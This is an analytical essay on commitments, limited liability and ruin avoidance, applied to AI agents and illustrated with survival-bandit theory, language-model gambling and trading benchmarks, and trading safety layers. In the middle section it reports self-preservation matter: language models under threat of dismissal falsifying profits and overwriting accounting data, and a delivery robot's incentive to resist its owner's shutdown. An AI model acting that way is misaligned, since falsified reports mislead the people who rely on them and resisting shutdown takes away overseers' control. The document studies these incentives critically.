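Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, describes how people can gain by giving up freedom of choice. He observes that nobody wants a lawsuit, but that a company's legal "right" to be sued lets it make promises, and so borrow and sign contracts. The ban on the risky project helps the borrower in the same way.

Most of Schelling's essay concerns commitments that shift a gain from one side to the other. For example, a buyer who values a house at $20,000 makes an enforceable $5,000 bet with a third party that he won't pay more than $16,000. A higher price would now cost him more than the house is worth to him, so the seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale. If the seller has already made a similar commitment not to sell for less than $19,000, there is no sale. The ban in the loan example, by contrast, creates a $20 gain and takes nothing from the lender.

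The ban works only if the lender knows about it before lending. Schelling calls it a needless loss of flexibility to make a commitment that the other side cannot see. The borrower must also be unable to lift the ban alone. A trading program's safety filter gives the lender no assurance if the program's owner can switch it off the day after the loan arrives.

Someone must also be able to check whether the borrower is complying. Schelling notes that agreements often have to refer to something observable instead of the thing the parties care about. Lenders can measure dividends and new debt, for instance, but not recklessness. A promise backed only by the threat of a lawsuit is weak if the borrower has no assets to pay damages. Where trust is lacking, Schelling suggests splitting a bargain into small steps. If the safe project has stages, the lender can fund one at a time and stop if the borrower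 departs from the plan.

### Limited liability and the value of staying alive

The borrower gambles because it has limited liability, meaning it can lose only what it holds and someone else bears the rest. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, by Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), studies how limited liability affects an agent that makes many decisions in a row. Their model generalises the one in *The Survival Bandit Problem*, by Charles Riou, Junya Honda and Masashi Sugiyama (2022). In a bandit problem, an agent repeatedly chooses among actions with random payoffs, and in the survival version it must stop when its budget runs out.

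The agent starts each round with a budget b. It chooses an action, receives a reward R, which may be negative, and adds it to the budget. If the loss is at least as large as the budget, the budget becomes zero, the agent stops, and it never accounts for the remainder. The agent therefore experiences a reward of max(−b, R). The value of having budget b in round t is

v_t(b) = E[max(−b, R)] + Σ P(b′ | b) v_{t+1}(b′),

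where the sum covers only budgets b′ above zero. The first term ignores losses beyond the budget, which encourages gambling. The second counts future rewards only if the agent survives, which encourages caution. The agent has no built-in taste for risk or safety, since it only adds up expected rewards.

The main example is an AI assistant whose budget is its user's goodwill. The user ends the conversation if goodwill reaches zero. A satisfied user gives the assistant 10 points, a neutral one 1 point, a dissatisfied one −20 and a very dissatisfied one −100. The assistant can ask for more detail, give a moderate answer or give an extreme one that goes into great depth.

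| Action | Possible rewards | Expected reward | Expected reward to an agent with budget 10 and one round left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask for more detail | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Moderate answer | 10 (90%) or −20 (10%) | 7 | 8 |
| Extreme answer | 10 (95%) or −100 (5%) | 4.5 | 9 |

With a budget of 10, a loss of 20 and a loss of 100 both count as a loss of 10. The extreme answer therefore looks best to the assistant because it fails less often, although its failures are far worse. With one round left, the assistant prefers the extreme answer at any budget below 50. Raising the budget from 10 to 50 lowers the reward the assistant expects from that round from 9 points to 7, because it has more to lose.

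With two rounds left, survival also has some value. At a budget of 10, the extreme answer is worth 9 + 0.95 × 8.5 ≈ 17.1 points, the moderate answer 15.7 and asking for detail 10.0. Asking guarantees that the agent reaches the next round, but this is worth little when only one round follows.

### When such agents turn cautious or reckless

Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that an agent with a large enough budget behaves as if it had no limit. If the budget could cover the worst possible loss in every remaining round, the agent chooses the action with the highest expected reward.

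An agent with a small budget becomes cautious when it has many rounds ahead. Suppose one action always gives the best chance of surviving the next round. The agent is certain to choose it if its advantage in survival probability is at least

(ε + v_max − v_min) / v_max,

where ε is the immediate reward the agent gives up, and v_max and v_min are the highest and lowest values of continuing. If continuing is worth between 980 and 1,000 points and caution costs 8 points now, an advantage of 2.8 percentage points is enough. This threshold usually falls as the horizon lengthens, provided that an agent with a low budget can build it up again within a few rounds. Dutta and Radner's firm, which has no final date, likewise becomes cautious close to bankruptcy.

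With a small budget and little time left, the agent becomes reckless. It prefers the action with the largest average gain, counting only the good outcomes, however bad the others are. In the assistant example, the agent gives extreme answers when the horizon is short and stops doing so once the horizon reaches somewhere between 100 and 200 rounds. At low budgets it then repeatedly asks for detail to build up goodwill, and once its budget is above 20 it eventually gives the moderate answer.

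Another of their examples shows that this can lead an agent to accept a bet with no expected profit. An agent with $1 can take a certain $1 each round or toss a fair coin to win or lose $10. With three rounds to play, it ends with $6.88 on average if it starts with the coin and $6.50 if it starts with the certain dollar. But half the time it loses the first toss, and someone else has to cover $9. With ten rounds to play, starting with the coin gives an average of $10, while taking the certain dollar every time gives $11. This agent values every dollar equally and gambles because it doesn't pay for all its losses, unlike a roulette player who turns to bold play because they need to reach a fixed target.

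Jarne Ornia and colleagues also tested five language models, all now superseded, on the coin game. In the three-round game, the three models that could reason at length chose the coin when the prompt encouraged calculation and the certain dollar when it called for a quick answer. The other two chose the certain dollar. With ten rounds, all five chose the certain dollar. The test used only a handful of prompts and was meant as an illustration, but the results fit the theory, in which an agent gambles because it calculates correctly.

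### Rewards, horizons and insurance

Rewarding an outcome that the dangerous action never produces can curb the assistant's recklessness. With one round left, a bonus of more than 8 points for a neutral user makes asking for detail the assistant's best choice. Jarne Ornia and colleagues prove that this method can always rule out an unwanted outcome if some action shares no outcomes with the actions that lead to that outcome. Penalising the worst outcome more heavily has no effect in the model, because a loss of 100 and a loss of a million both count as 10.

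The remedy leaves the person worse off on average, since asking for detail gives them only 1 point, while the extreme answer averages 4.5 even when its disasters are counted in full. The moderate answer is best for the person, but it is hard to steer the assistant to it. A bonus for satisfied users favours the extreme answer, which satisfies people slightly more often, so the designer would have to reward the assistant for leaving people dissatisfied. If the designer can make the assistant count the full loss of 100, the assistant gives the moderate answer without these measures.

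The other remedy is to lengthen the agent's horizon. The number of extra rounds needed before the agent prefers a safer action is roughly proportional to the value of continuing divided by the safer action's advantage in survival probability. If that advantage is small, the horizon must be much longer, and the agent may become more cautious than its owner wants.

Jarne Ornia and colleagues assume that the agent, unlike real agents, knows all the odds and plans perfectly. Their example still shows that a survival constraint is a poor way to correct for limited liability. The table again assumes one round and a budget of 10, and the last column includes the losses that the assistant ignores.

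| Rule | What the assistant does | Expected reward to the assistant | Expected reward to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Extreme answer | 9 | 4.5 |
| No extreme answers | Moderate answer | 8 | 7 |
| Nothing that could end the conversation | Asks for more detail | 1 | 1 |

The ban on extreme answers lowers the assistant's score by one point and raises the person's by 2.5 points. The survival constraint leaves both worse off than having no rule, because the moderate answer could also end the conversation.

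Insurance can also make an agent take account of losses it would not otherwise pay. If the points were dollars, the losses beyond the assistant's budget would average 4.5 for the extreme answer and 1 for the moderate one. An insurer that covers these losses at a fair price charges the assistant those averages. The assistant's expected rewards are then 4.5 for the extreme answer and 7 for the moderate one, so it chooses the moderate answer. The insurer must be able to tell which answer the assistant gives, because under a flat premium the extreme answer would still have the higher expected reward.

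People and firms are judgment-proof if they lack the assets to compensate their victims fully. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that the law has to make insurance compulsory for them, since they have no reason to insure against damages they will never pay. It also cites strong evidence from environmental liability that people and firms respond to being judgment-proof. This is less of a problem for an owner who pools many agents, as long as the pool can pay for any loss the agents cause.

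Similar questions arise for software that trades or signs contracts. *How to Count AIs* (2026) proposes limited-liability companies for AI agents, partly to encourage people to deploy them through an identifiable legal entity. It stresses that owners would still face some liability, because several existing legal doctrines can hold them responsible for harm, and it accepts that experience may show they should bear more. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) argues that a firm run by agents must expose itself to enforceable losses, through collateral or insurance, before others can trust it. Collateral played a similar role in the borrower's case, where $30 of it made a ban unnecessary.

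### Keeping the agent running and keeping others safe

Protecting an agent from ruin is different from protecting other people from irreversible harm. A survival constraint that requires a delivery robot to keep itself in operation would permit it to swerve into pedestrians to avoid a van, but forbid it to stop in the van's path to shield a child.

A permanent shutdown also counts as ruin, so a rule against ruin, taken literally, would require the robot to stop its owner from switching it off, even if the owner was doing so to protect someone. A robot that maximises its total reward has a similar but weaker incentive. If it expects to make 100 more trips at 80 points each, reducing the chance of a shutdown by one percentage point is worth 80 points, as much as one trip.

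The strength of this incentive depends on where the designer puts zero on the reward scale. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) studies an idealised agent that knows how its environment works, and treats death as a reward of zero forever. The agent avoids certain death if all other rewards are zero or more, and seeks death if they are all negative. If the robot's designer subtracted 100 points from every completed trip, the direct route would still score 10 points more than the safe one, at −10 against −20, but the robot would do best by getting itself destroyed, which scores 0.

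Experiments with language models show how pressure to stay in operation might harm others. In *Survive at All Costs*, Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026) had four models from 2025 prepare a company's annual accounts, five times each, and told them that repeated losses would lead to their dismissal. All the reports for the two profitable years were correct, but in the third loss-making year 14 of the 20 reports showed false profits. In nine of the 20 runs, the model also overwrote the original data for that year. Comparing good and bad years doesn't separate the effect of the threat from the effect of the losses, since a model might also invent profits to please the board. In either case, the false reports would mislead anyone relying on them.

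*Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025) examines a conflict between survival and an assigned task. Agents in its simulation were told to fetch treasure, and some followed this instruction less often when the way led through a poisonous zone. Adding one sentence to the prompt, saying that the agents were players in a simulation game, markedly changed some models' survival behaviour. The paper describes its results as evidence of genuine survival instincts, but an instinct would presumably be less sensitive to wording.

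*Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* also describes a way to set the reward for death explicitly. If the robot normally earns 80 points a trip, its designer could credit it with 80 points for each trip it misses after a shutdown. The robot would then have no reason to resist or seek a shutdown. But if the designer also gave this credit after an accident, the robot would always go through the crowd, because being destroyed would not reduce its future rewards. The designer therefore has to treat a shutdown by the owner differently from destruction in the crowd, which a general rule against ruin does not do.

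## Language-model agents with money at risk

Jarne Ornia and colleagues asked language models only a few questions about a coin toss. Other researchers have given models a balance and let them bet, trade or run a shop until they stopped or the money ran out. In most of these experiments, limits reduced the losses of agents that were bad at judging how much to risk. No limit made a losing agent profitable, and in one trading experiment two agents lost more with limits than without.

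### A slot machine where the best stake is zero

Lee, Shin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Develop Gambling Addiction?*, gave six models $100 a game to play a simulated slot machine. Each bet had a 30% chance of paying three times the stake, so each dollar bet lost 10 cents on average. Every bet was $10 in one version, while in the other the model chose a stake from $5 to $100. The model could stop at any point in either version. Each model played 1,600 games of each version, using 32 different prompts.

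The best policy was not to play, whether the goal was to maximise long-run growth or expected winnings, because the Kelly formula gives a negative stake for this bet.

| Model | Bankrupt, $10 bets | Bankrupt, free choice | Average loss, $10 bets | Average loss, free choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0% | 21.3% | $1.69 | $11.00 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0% | 6.3% | $1.60 | $7.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 3.1% | 48.1% | $5.34 | $27.00 |
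| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 0% | 20.5% | $4.90 | $51.77 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.4% | 72.3% | $9.96 | $59.63 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0% | 5.4% | $4.25 | $16.99 |

Every model went bankrupt more often and lost more money when it could choose its stakes. But a model's bankruptcy rate did not reliably indicate how much it lost. Gemini went bankrupt more than twice as often as Claude but lost about half as much. Claude made small bets for 28 rounds on average and staked $483 in total, while Gemini played for four rounds and staked $177. As in roulette, small bets gave the house more chances to take its share. The Claude games that did not end in bankruptcy still lost about $39 on average, and a rule that only prevented bankruptcy would not have prevented those losses.

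Free choice also allowed bets larger than $10, so Lee and colleagues ran a second test with the same maximum in both versions. In one version the stake was always the maximum, which was $10, $30, $50 or $70, and in the other the model could stake any amount up to it. The average bankruptcy rate of the three models in this test was higher with free choice at every maximum, by 7 to 45 percentage points. Part of the gap arose because some models were less willing to play when the fixed stake was large. GPT-4o-mini placed a bet in only 36% of games when the stake was fixed at $70. Gemini, however, played every game in both versions at the $70 maximum. It went bankrupt in 20% of games with the fixed stake and in 62% with free choice, although its average bet was smaller when it could choose.

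The clearest result comes from an experiment that gave Llama one more freedom at a time. The last column is calculated from the amounts staked, at a loss of 10 cents per dollar.

| Rule | Bankrupt | Bet again after a first loss | Average rounds | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every stake is $70 | 2% | 18% | 1.0 | $7 |
| Model picks one stake, up to $70, and keeps it | 5% | 45% | 1.9 | $7 |
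| Model picks a new stake each round, up to $70 | 85% | 100% | 15.9 | $49 |
| Model picks a new stake each round, up to $100 | 80% | 100% | 15.1 | $47 |

Bankruptcy is much more common when the model can change its stake after a loss. Llama usually stopped after one loss when its stake was fixed, but always bet again when it could change the stake. It then bet less per round but lost seven times as much overall. Lowering the maximum bet from $100 to $70 made no useful difference. A rule that led this model to stop did help, but a cap on bet size doesn't necessarily lead it to stop.

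Lee and colleagues also tested whether information could replace the limit. Prompts that gave both the odds and the payout lowered bankruptcy by only 5 to 8 percentage points compared with other prompts that had the same number of added elements. Telling the models outright that the game lost money and that stopping at once was best had a larger effect. With free stakes of up to $70, this advice cut Gemini's bankruptcy rate from 32% to 2% and Gemma's from 15% to zero, so for these two models it could largely replace the limit. Llama's rate fell from 82% to 47%, still far above the 6% it had with a fixed stake and no advice.

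In a separate investment game, asking models to set their own target nearly doubled the bankruptcy rate, from about 19% to 36%. The models also chose the riskiest of three gambles more often. All three gambles lost 10% of the stake on average, so choosing the riskiest resembles bold play, which is sensible for someone who must reach a fixed sum. But the models got no reward for reaching their targets, and they raised the target partway through at least a quarter of games.

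### Newer models and a season of football bets

All six of these models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) compares successive OpenAI models in a gambling task and reports that the later ones took more risks. Taking more risk is a mistake only if the odds are unfavorable or the stakes are too large, so this result alone does not mean that newer models would go bankrupt more often.

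*KellyBench* (Grady, Parker and colleagues, 2026) tested five models from early 2026 on a harder problem, in which the agent had to work out the probabilities itself. Each model started with the equivalent of £100,000 and bet on the 2023–24 English Premier League season at real bookmakers' odds, using decades of past results. It had to place at least one bet on each of 120 match days, but a bet of a penny was enough. Each model played the season five times.

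| Model | Average return | Best run | Worst run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −7.9% | +34.1% | −32.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | −11.2% | +21.5% | −44.7% |
| GLM-5 | −51.6% | −14.3% | −100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −66.0% | +33.7% | −100% |
| Kimi K2.5 | −89.6% | −77.7% | −100% |

Six of the 25 runs lost everything and only three made a profit, mainly because the models forecast badly. On the bets they placed, all five models' forecasts were less accurate than the bookmakers' odds, which also included a margin of about 5%.

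Smaller stakes reduce the losses from a bad forecast, as they did for gamblers who overestimated their edge, though no staking rule can correct the forecast. Suppose a bettor believes a team has a 50% chance of winning when the true chance is 43%, and a winning bet returns 2.2 times the stake. With the wrong probability, the Kelly formula gives a stake of 8.3% of the bankroll. After 200 such bets, the typical bettor has 18% of the starting money left. Staking a quarter as much leaves 76%, and staking pennies leaves almost all of it.

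GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, the two models that never lost everything, followed systematic staking rules and held back when they found no advantage. In one run, GPT-5.4 concluded that it could not beat the market and made only penny bets for the rest of the season. These two models also made the best forecasts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of their staking. Grady and colleagues did not run the same model with and without a cap.

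In many runs, the model failed to apply rules it had written itself. In seven of the 25, it wrote code for Kelly staking but never used it when placing bets. Kimi K2.5 wrote a correct function for quarter-Kelly stakes but could not get its betting commands to work with it. In one run, it accidentally staked about £114,000, 98% of its remaining money, on Burnley against Luton. A cap on stakes inside the betting tool would have stopped that bet regardless of the model's code.

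### Cash reserves in a simulated business

A business can fail while profitable on paper, because it has to pay suppliers before customers' money arrives. In *E-Commerce Bench*, Fan, Shen and colleagues (2026) had 18 models run online shops for a simulated year, five times each, starting with ¥100,000. Escrow held revenue for nine days, and the agent then had to transfer it to its bank account. Ten consecutive days with a negative bank balance ended the run. *CEO-Bench* (2026), a 500-day simulation of a software company, is stricter and ends as soon as cash falls below zero.

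Four models accounted for all ten bankruptcies in the 90 shop runs. GPT-5.5 went bankrupt in two of its five runs, both on day 17, before it had received any revenue. Its average final wealth was still ¥702,000, the third highest. If the two bankrupt runs ended with nothing, the other three averaged about ¥1.17 million, so a rule that prevented both bankruptcies without slowing growth would have raised GPT-5.5's average by up to ¥470,000.

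Such a rule might slow growth. Three models kept more than ¥15,000 in the bank throughout every run, and they finished sixth, tenth and eleventh. The two highest earners, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, kept the smallest average reserves of the 14 models that never went bankrupt. Those two ended with ¥1.43 million and ¥805,000 on average, against ¥301,000 for the model in sixth place. Fan and colleagues conclude that a large cash buffer helps a model survive but limits its growth, much as de Finetti's insurer can survive longer by postponing dividends.

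The ranking is weak evidence for the second half of that conclusion, because the models differed in many ways besides their reserves. A model that plans its cash well can safely hold less of it. Five runs also provide little evidence about safety. An agent with a 20% chance of bankruptcy each year would avoid it in all five runs about a third of the time.

Across all the runs, the bank balance was negative on 177 days, and on 66 of them the agent had enough money in its account with the shopping platform to cover the shortfall. An automatic transfer would have cleared those overdrafts without cancelling any purchases. This rule is narrower than a minimum reserve and would leave the agent free to invest.

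### An automatic stop for trading agents

*What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) presents the largest record of trading agents outside a benchmark. It comes from the DX Research Group, which built both of the fleets it studied. In the first, 3,505 accounts traded speculative cryptocurrencies with users' real money for 21 days in February and March 2026, and only 16% finished in profit. The second, which began in June, had between 500 and 599 agents over its lifetime, most of them trading with simulated money at live prices.

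The evidence on ruin comes from the second fleet, whose agents traded perpetual futures with leverage. These contracts follow the price of an asset and have no expiry date. With leverage of 5, a deposit of $1,000 controls a position of $5,000, and a price move of somewhat less than 20% against the agent uses up the deposit. The exchange then closes the position, which is called liquidation. The agent loses that deposit but can keep trading with any other money it has, so liquidation ruins the position but not necessarily the agent.

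Of 6,400 closed positions, 205 (3.2%) ended in liquidation, and these accounted for 74% of the gross loss. The agents did not adjust their leverage to volatility. Their median leverage was 5 in both the calmest sixth of the markets they entered and the most volatile sixth, where prices moved almost six times as much. The liquidation rate rose from 0.7% in the calmest sixth to 4.3% in the most volatile.

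Agents set to follow price trends and trade as often as the system allowed accounted for 62% of liquidations but only about 11% of positions. Trend-following agents set to any lower trading frequency had no liquidations in 411 positions. The sample is small, but it suggests that owners could have avoided many of the liquidations by configuring their agents differently.

Barton and colleagues then compared each position's actual result with what it would have been under a mechanical rule that closed the position after a 2% move against the agent or a 4% move in its favour. The rule would have earned an extra 39 basis points (0.39%) per position, or $19.50 on a $5,000 position.

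| Positions | Share of all positions | Average gain from the automatic exit | Contribution to the overall average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ended in liquidation | 3.2% | 717 basis points | 23 |
| All others | 96.8% | 16.6 basis points | 16 |

About 60% of the benefit therefore came from preventing blow-ups. The rest came from ordinary positions, including some that the agent had held until a gain turned into a loss. A limit on losses explains the benefit from preventing blow-ups better than the benefit from ordinary positions, because the mechanical exit also took profits at 4%.

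None of the 16 exit rules that Barton and colleagues tried made the fleet of agents profitable. The best lost 9.5 basis points per position, though its margin of error includes a small profit. The agents had no skill at predicting prices. Fees were not the main problem, since up to late July the fleet lost $217,000 at a standard fee and would have lost $148,000 with no fee.

Asking the agents to think about the danger did not work. When they stated how far the price would have to move to cause liquidation, their positions were the same size as when they did not. Those positions were liquidated 5.8% of the time, against 1.2% for the rest. Barton and colleagues read the statement as a sign that an agent already intended to take a large risk. They prefer to attach the exit to the order itself, so that no position can open without one. The existing software did not guarantee this. In one 48-hour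 period, a technical error left 24 of 35 new positions without their protective orders.

The 39 basis points may not carry over to real trading. The simulated accounts always traded at the current price, whereas a real order to sell into a falling market often gets a worse one. On the other hand, the simulation liquidated positions roughly half as readily as the real exchange would, so a real fleet might have had more blow-ups to prevent. Barton and colleagues also have a commercial interest in the agents and in showing that the agents' losses are easy to fix. They do report that both fleets lacked any trading advantage and that the second did worse than ordinary retail traders on the same exchange.

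### Risk rules against simply holding the assets

An owner who wants smaller losses can also hold the assets without trading. Xue (2026), in *Representation Signatures and Risk-Feedback Alignment in LLM Trading Agents*, compares trading with holding in a test environment called TradeArena. Its main trading agent is a fixed program, not a language model. The risk rules cap how much of the portfolio can go into one asset and how much the agent can trade at once.

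The table shows results for weekly decisions about the S&P 500 share index, Bitcoin and Ethereum. Each cell gives the total return, then the largest drawdown.

| Period | Agent with risk rules | Agent without them | Holding the assets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021–2026 | 13.6%, 36.6% | 7.5%, 51.0% | 14.3%, 62.6% |
| 2021–2023 | −15.9%, 36.6% | −35.1%, 51.0% | −34.2%, 62.6% |
| 2022–2024 | 15.1%, 25.3% | 43.9%, 29.3% | 46.4%, 38.8% |
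| 2023–2025 | 34.7%, 27.4% | 53.6%, 26.8% | 60.7%, 38.4% |
| 2024–2026 | 2.1%, 19.6% | 39.5%, 15.6% | 15.4%, 37.2% |

Over the full five years, the rules nearly doubled the agent's return, but that result depends on the crash at the start. In each of the three later periods, the rules reduced the return by 19 to 37 percentage points, and in the last two they did not reduce the drawdown. Compared with holding the assets, the agent with rules had a smaller drawdown in every period but a higher return only in the first. An investor who held less of the same assets and kept the rest in cash would also have had a smaller drawdown, but Xue does not test that alternative.

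In artificial markets where the agent's signals did predict prices, it returned 40.6% with the rules and 46.5% without them, while holding returned 26.9%. Because the agent beat holding by more without the rules, its advantage came from the signals, not the rules.

Xue also had two language models make the weekly decisions for a year. Both lost money, and the rules lowered their returns while only slightly reducing their drawdowns.

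| Agent | Return | Largest drawdown |
|---|---|---|
| Model A with rules | −30.6% | 38.3% |
| Model A without rules | −16.6% | 40.0% |
| Model B with rules | −10.3% | 27.7% |
| Model B without rules | −8.9% | 31.7% |

These are single runs, so chance may explain much of the difference. The simulator also rejected fewer orders when the rules were on, which may have let more of the models' bad trades through. The experiment does not support the idea that risk rules raise the returns of an agent that picks assets badly.

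The rules blocked some obvious errors. In an experiment with 51 American shares, GPT-5.5 tried to put the equivalent of 160% of its money into Alphabet's two classes of stock, whose prices move almost identically. The rules cut this to less than 10%. Under the rules, GPT-5.5 still lost 2.2% and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost 0.5% over 40 trading hours, while holding all 51 shares gained 0.7%. That period is far too short to rank the three.

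Much of the wider research on trading agents is poorly suited to measuring the value of avoiding ruin. *Agentic Trading* (Xia, You and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 80 studies in which agents made trades and received the results. Only 47 reported transaction costs, and 48 controlled for survivorship bias, the distortion that comes from testing only on assets that still exist. Leaving out companies and currencies that collapsed makes ruin look rarer than it was, and so makes forbidding it look less useful.

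Software agents outside finance can also do permanent damage, for instance by deleting a database or sending a payment to the wrong account. None of these studies measures how blocking such actions affects an agent's net output. A fair test would run the same agent on the same tasks with and without the block. Net output would be the work completed minus the damage, with further deductions for the legitimate actions the block stopped and the time people spent approving exceptions.

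## When the claim misleads as an argument for safety products

Some agents lose money, so there is a market for software that restricts what they do. Sellers can usually show that the software has some benefit. But a smaller drawdown, a higher return and a lower chance of ruin are separate benefits, and a buyer who sees evidence of one may assume the other two.

### A survivability layer for trading agents

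In *Execution Is the New Attack Surface*, Borjigin, Stadnyk and colleagues (2026) test a "survivability layer" for agents that trade cryptocurrencies. Three of the five researchers work at the company True Trading, and the group also distributes the layer as an add-on for other people's agents.

The layer sits between the trading program and the exchange, and approves, shrinks or refuses each order. By default, it caps leverage at 3 in a calm market, 2 in a volatile one and 1 in an extreme one. In one example, the program submits an order with leverage of 5 in an extreme market. The layer lowers the leverage to 1, shrinks the position and makes the program wait two minutes before trading again.

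Borjigin and colleagues replayed real prices of Bitcoin and Ethereum perpetual futures from September to November 2025 in 15-minute steps and simulated the trades. One agent traded without limits. Another followed the fixed rules of a conventional trading system, which capped leverage, position size and order frequency and closed losing positions automatically. Three more used versions of the layer.

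| Protection | Maximum drawdown | Average return in the worst 1% of steps | Liquidations |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.4% | −0.403% | 0 |
| Fixed rules | 11.8% | −0.056% | 0 |
| Layer with exposure limits only | 3.3% | −0.010% | 0 |
| Layer with exposure limits and waiting periods | 3.6% | −0.010% | 0 |
| Full layer | 3.2% | −0.010% | 0 |

The full layer cut the maximum drawdown by 93%, but conventional fixed rules achieved four fifths of that reduction. No agent suffered a liquidation, even without protection. The layer therefore never prevented ruin in this experiment, so the results cannot be used to measure the value of preventing it.

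Average returns were negative with and without the layer. Borjigin and colleagues report intervals that correspond to average daily losses of 0.48% to 0.95% for the unprotected agent and 0.16% to 0.22% for the agent with the full layer. Someone who held cash would have done better than either agent, with no losses and no drawdown.

The layer's formal goal leads to the same answer. Borjigin and colleagues define it as making the worst losses as small as possible, subject to a minimum average return and a maximum probability of liquidation. Cash meets this goal perfectly if the minimum return is zero or less, and the full layer's results don't qualify if it is above zero. The score they propose for tuning the layer includes drawdown and extreme losses but not return.

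They write that the layer "does not aim to improve prediction accuracy" and mainly removes extreme losses, so it would be unfair to blame it for a bad strategy. But they also report that it improved the average return in this period, and anything that makes an agent trade less will do that when its strategy is losing money.

To find out whether the layer adds anything beyond smaller stakes, a buyer would need an exposure-matched comparison, in which the unprotected agent takes as much risk on average as the protected one. The study has none, and it doesn't give the average size of the positions. A rough substitute is possible. Suppose the unprotected agent had staked one fortieth as much on every trade, and its gains and losses had shrunk in proportion. Its worst 1% of steps would have been about as bad as with the full layer. Its maximum drawdown would have been about 1.5%, half the layer's,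 and its average loss about a tenth of the layer's. (The researchers also injected some orders that broke the agent's limits, and this calculation shrinks those too.)

Even this estimate is shaky, because the published figures are inconsistent. A loss of 0.16% a day over three months adds up to about 14%, so the drawdown must have been at least that large, but the published drawdown is 3.2%. Either the replay covered fewer steps than the stated period or one of the figures is wrong.

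### What to ask about any such claim

A buyer can put the same questions to anyone who says that a limit pays for itself.

1. Does the comparison use the same yardstick throughout? Capping the all-in coin gambler's stake at the Kelly fraction makes wealth grow, but lowers expected wealth after 100 tosses by 97%.
2. Is the baseline competent? Fixed rules had already cut the crypto agent's drawdown to 11.8%, so the full layer deserves credit only for the rest of the fall, to 3.2%.
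3. Do both agents take the same amount of risk on average? The crypto agent could have had equally small extreme losses by staking a fortieth as much.
4. What is the horizon? The delivery robot's direct route has the higher expected total over 20 trips and the lower one over 50.
5. Does the result include the cost of wrongly blocked actions? A layer that halves a profitable trade costs the agent half the profit, even though it refused nothing.
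6. Does the average include the failed runs? GPT-5.5's simulated shops averaged ¥702,000, but about ¥1.17 million without the two bankruptcies.
7. Whose return is it? Banning extreme answers cost the AI assistant one point and gained the person it was advising 2.5.

The answers to some of these questions can help a seller's case. Leaving out bankrupt runs overstates the unprotected agent's returns, so counting them makes a limit look better. A long horizon also favours the limit if ruin would end a large future income.

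A claim can be wrong on one of these points without any dishonesty or commercial motive. For example, Oh and colleagues' summary of their filter theorem differs from the theorem itself because the baseline changed.

### Environmental rules that were supposed to raise profits

Economists have debated a very similar claim since the 1990s. In *Toward a New Conception of the Environment-Competitiveness Relationship*, Porter and van der Linde (1995) proposed that well-designed environmental standards prompt firms to innovate, and that the resulting savings, which they called innovation offsets, can cover some or all of the compliance cost, or even exceed it.

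Most economists believed the opposite, for the reason given by the smaller-set argument. They assumed that firms would already have taken any profitable opportunity. Porter and van der Linde answer that real firms miss many such opportunities because they have limited attention, poor information and managers whose interests differ from the firm's. A rule can draw attention to waste that a firm has never measured, or put pressure on managers who would otherwise change nothing.

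Their evidence includes Green Lights, a programme in which the US Environmental Protection Agency advised companies on saving electricity. Nearly 80% of the lighting projects that companies reported paid for themselves within two years, yet the companies had not done them before joining. This is good evidence that firms miss profitable opportunities, but weaker evidence for regulation, because Green Lights was voluntary and the companies needed advice and some persuasion rather than a ban on the old lamps.

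Porter and van der Linde also argue that a strict rule can cost a firm less than a lax one. A firm can meet a lax rule by treating its waste at the end of the process, which only adds expense, while a strict rule may force it to redesign the process and find savings. When Dow Chemical had to close ponds in which it evaporated wastewater, it spent $250,000 on a new process that saved $2.4 million a year.

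Other cases look less impressive against a different baseline. At one plant, 3M spent $60,000 to replace a solvent with water in the coating of tablets. The change saved $15,000 a year on solvent and avoided the purchase of $180,000 of pollution-control equipment. It was an immediate bargain compared with buying the equipment. But 3M would not have needed the equipment without the rule, so against a baseline of no rule, it spent $60,000 to save $15,000 a year, which takes four years to pay back. The case shows that 3M found a cheap way to comply, but it doesn't show that complying raised profits.

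Palmer, Oates and Portney (1995) replied in the same issue with *Tightening Environmental Standards*. They accept that offsets occur but consider them special cases, "minuscule relative to control costs". The Wilson Quarterly's *Do Green Regulations Pay?* gives their figures for the United States in 1992 as $102 billion of spending on pollution control and less than $2 billion of offsets. They point out that, with hundreds of thousands of regulated firms, it would be hard not to find some that gained. They also asked officials at Dow and three other companies among the success stories, who each described environmental protection as a significant net cost to the company, despite savings in some instances.

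Both sides can be right about their own evidence. *The Porter Hypothesis at 20* (Ambec, Cohen and colleagues, 2011) cites David Popp's explanation that the returns to research are very uneven, so a few innovations save far more than compliance costs even though the average one does not. Case studies tend to find those few innovations, while national accounts measure the average.

Ambec and colleagues also describe conditions under which a rule could raise an ordinary firm's profit. A manager who keeps postponing investments with immediate costs and later benefits does better when a rule sets a deadline. Managers may exaggerate the cost of new technology to get a bigger budget, and a rule can reduce what they gain by exaggerating. Firms in an industry may each hold back from research because rivals would copy the results, and a rule that makes them all invest can leave them all better off.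 This last case resembles the loan that a borrower can get only under a binding ban, because the benefit depends on what others do and even a perfectly managed firm could not obtain it alone.

### What later studies found

Much of the later disagreement comes from using the name "Porter hypothesis" for different claims. The weak version is that regulation leads to innovation, and the strong version is that the innovation more than offsets the cost of the regulation. Evidence for the weak version is fairly good. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) combined 58 papers in *Revisiting the Porter hypothesis* and described the overall hypothesis as confirmed, but they measured green innovation, which a firm can produce at a loss.

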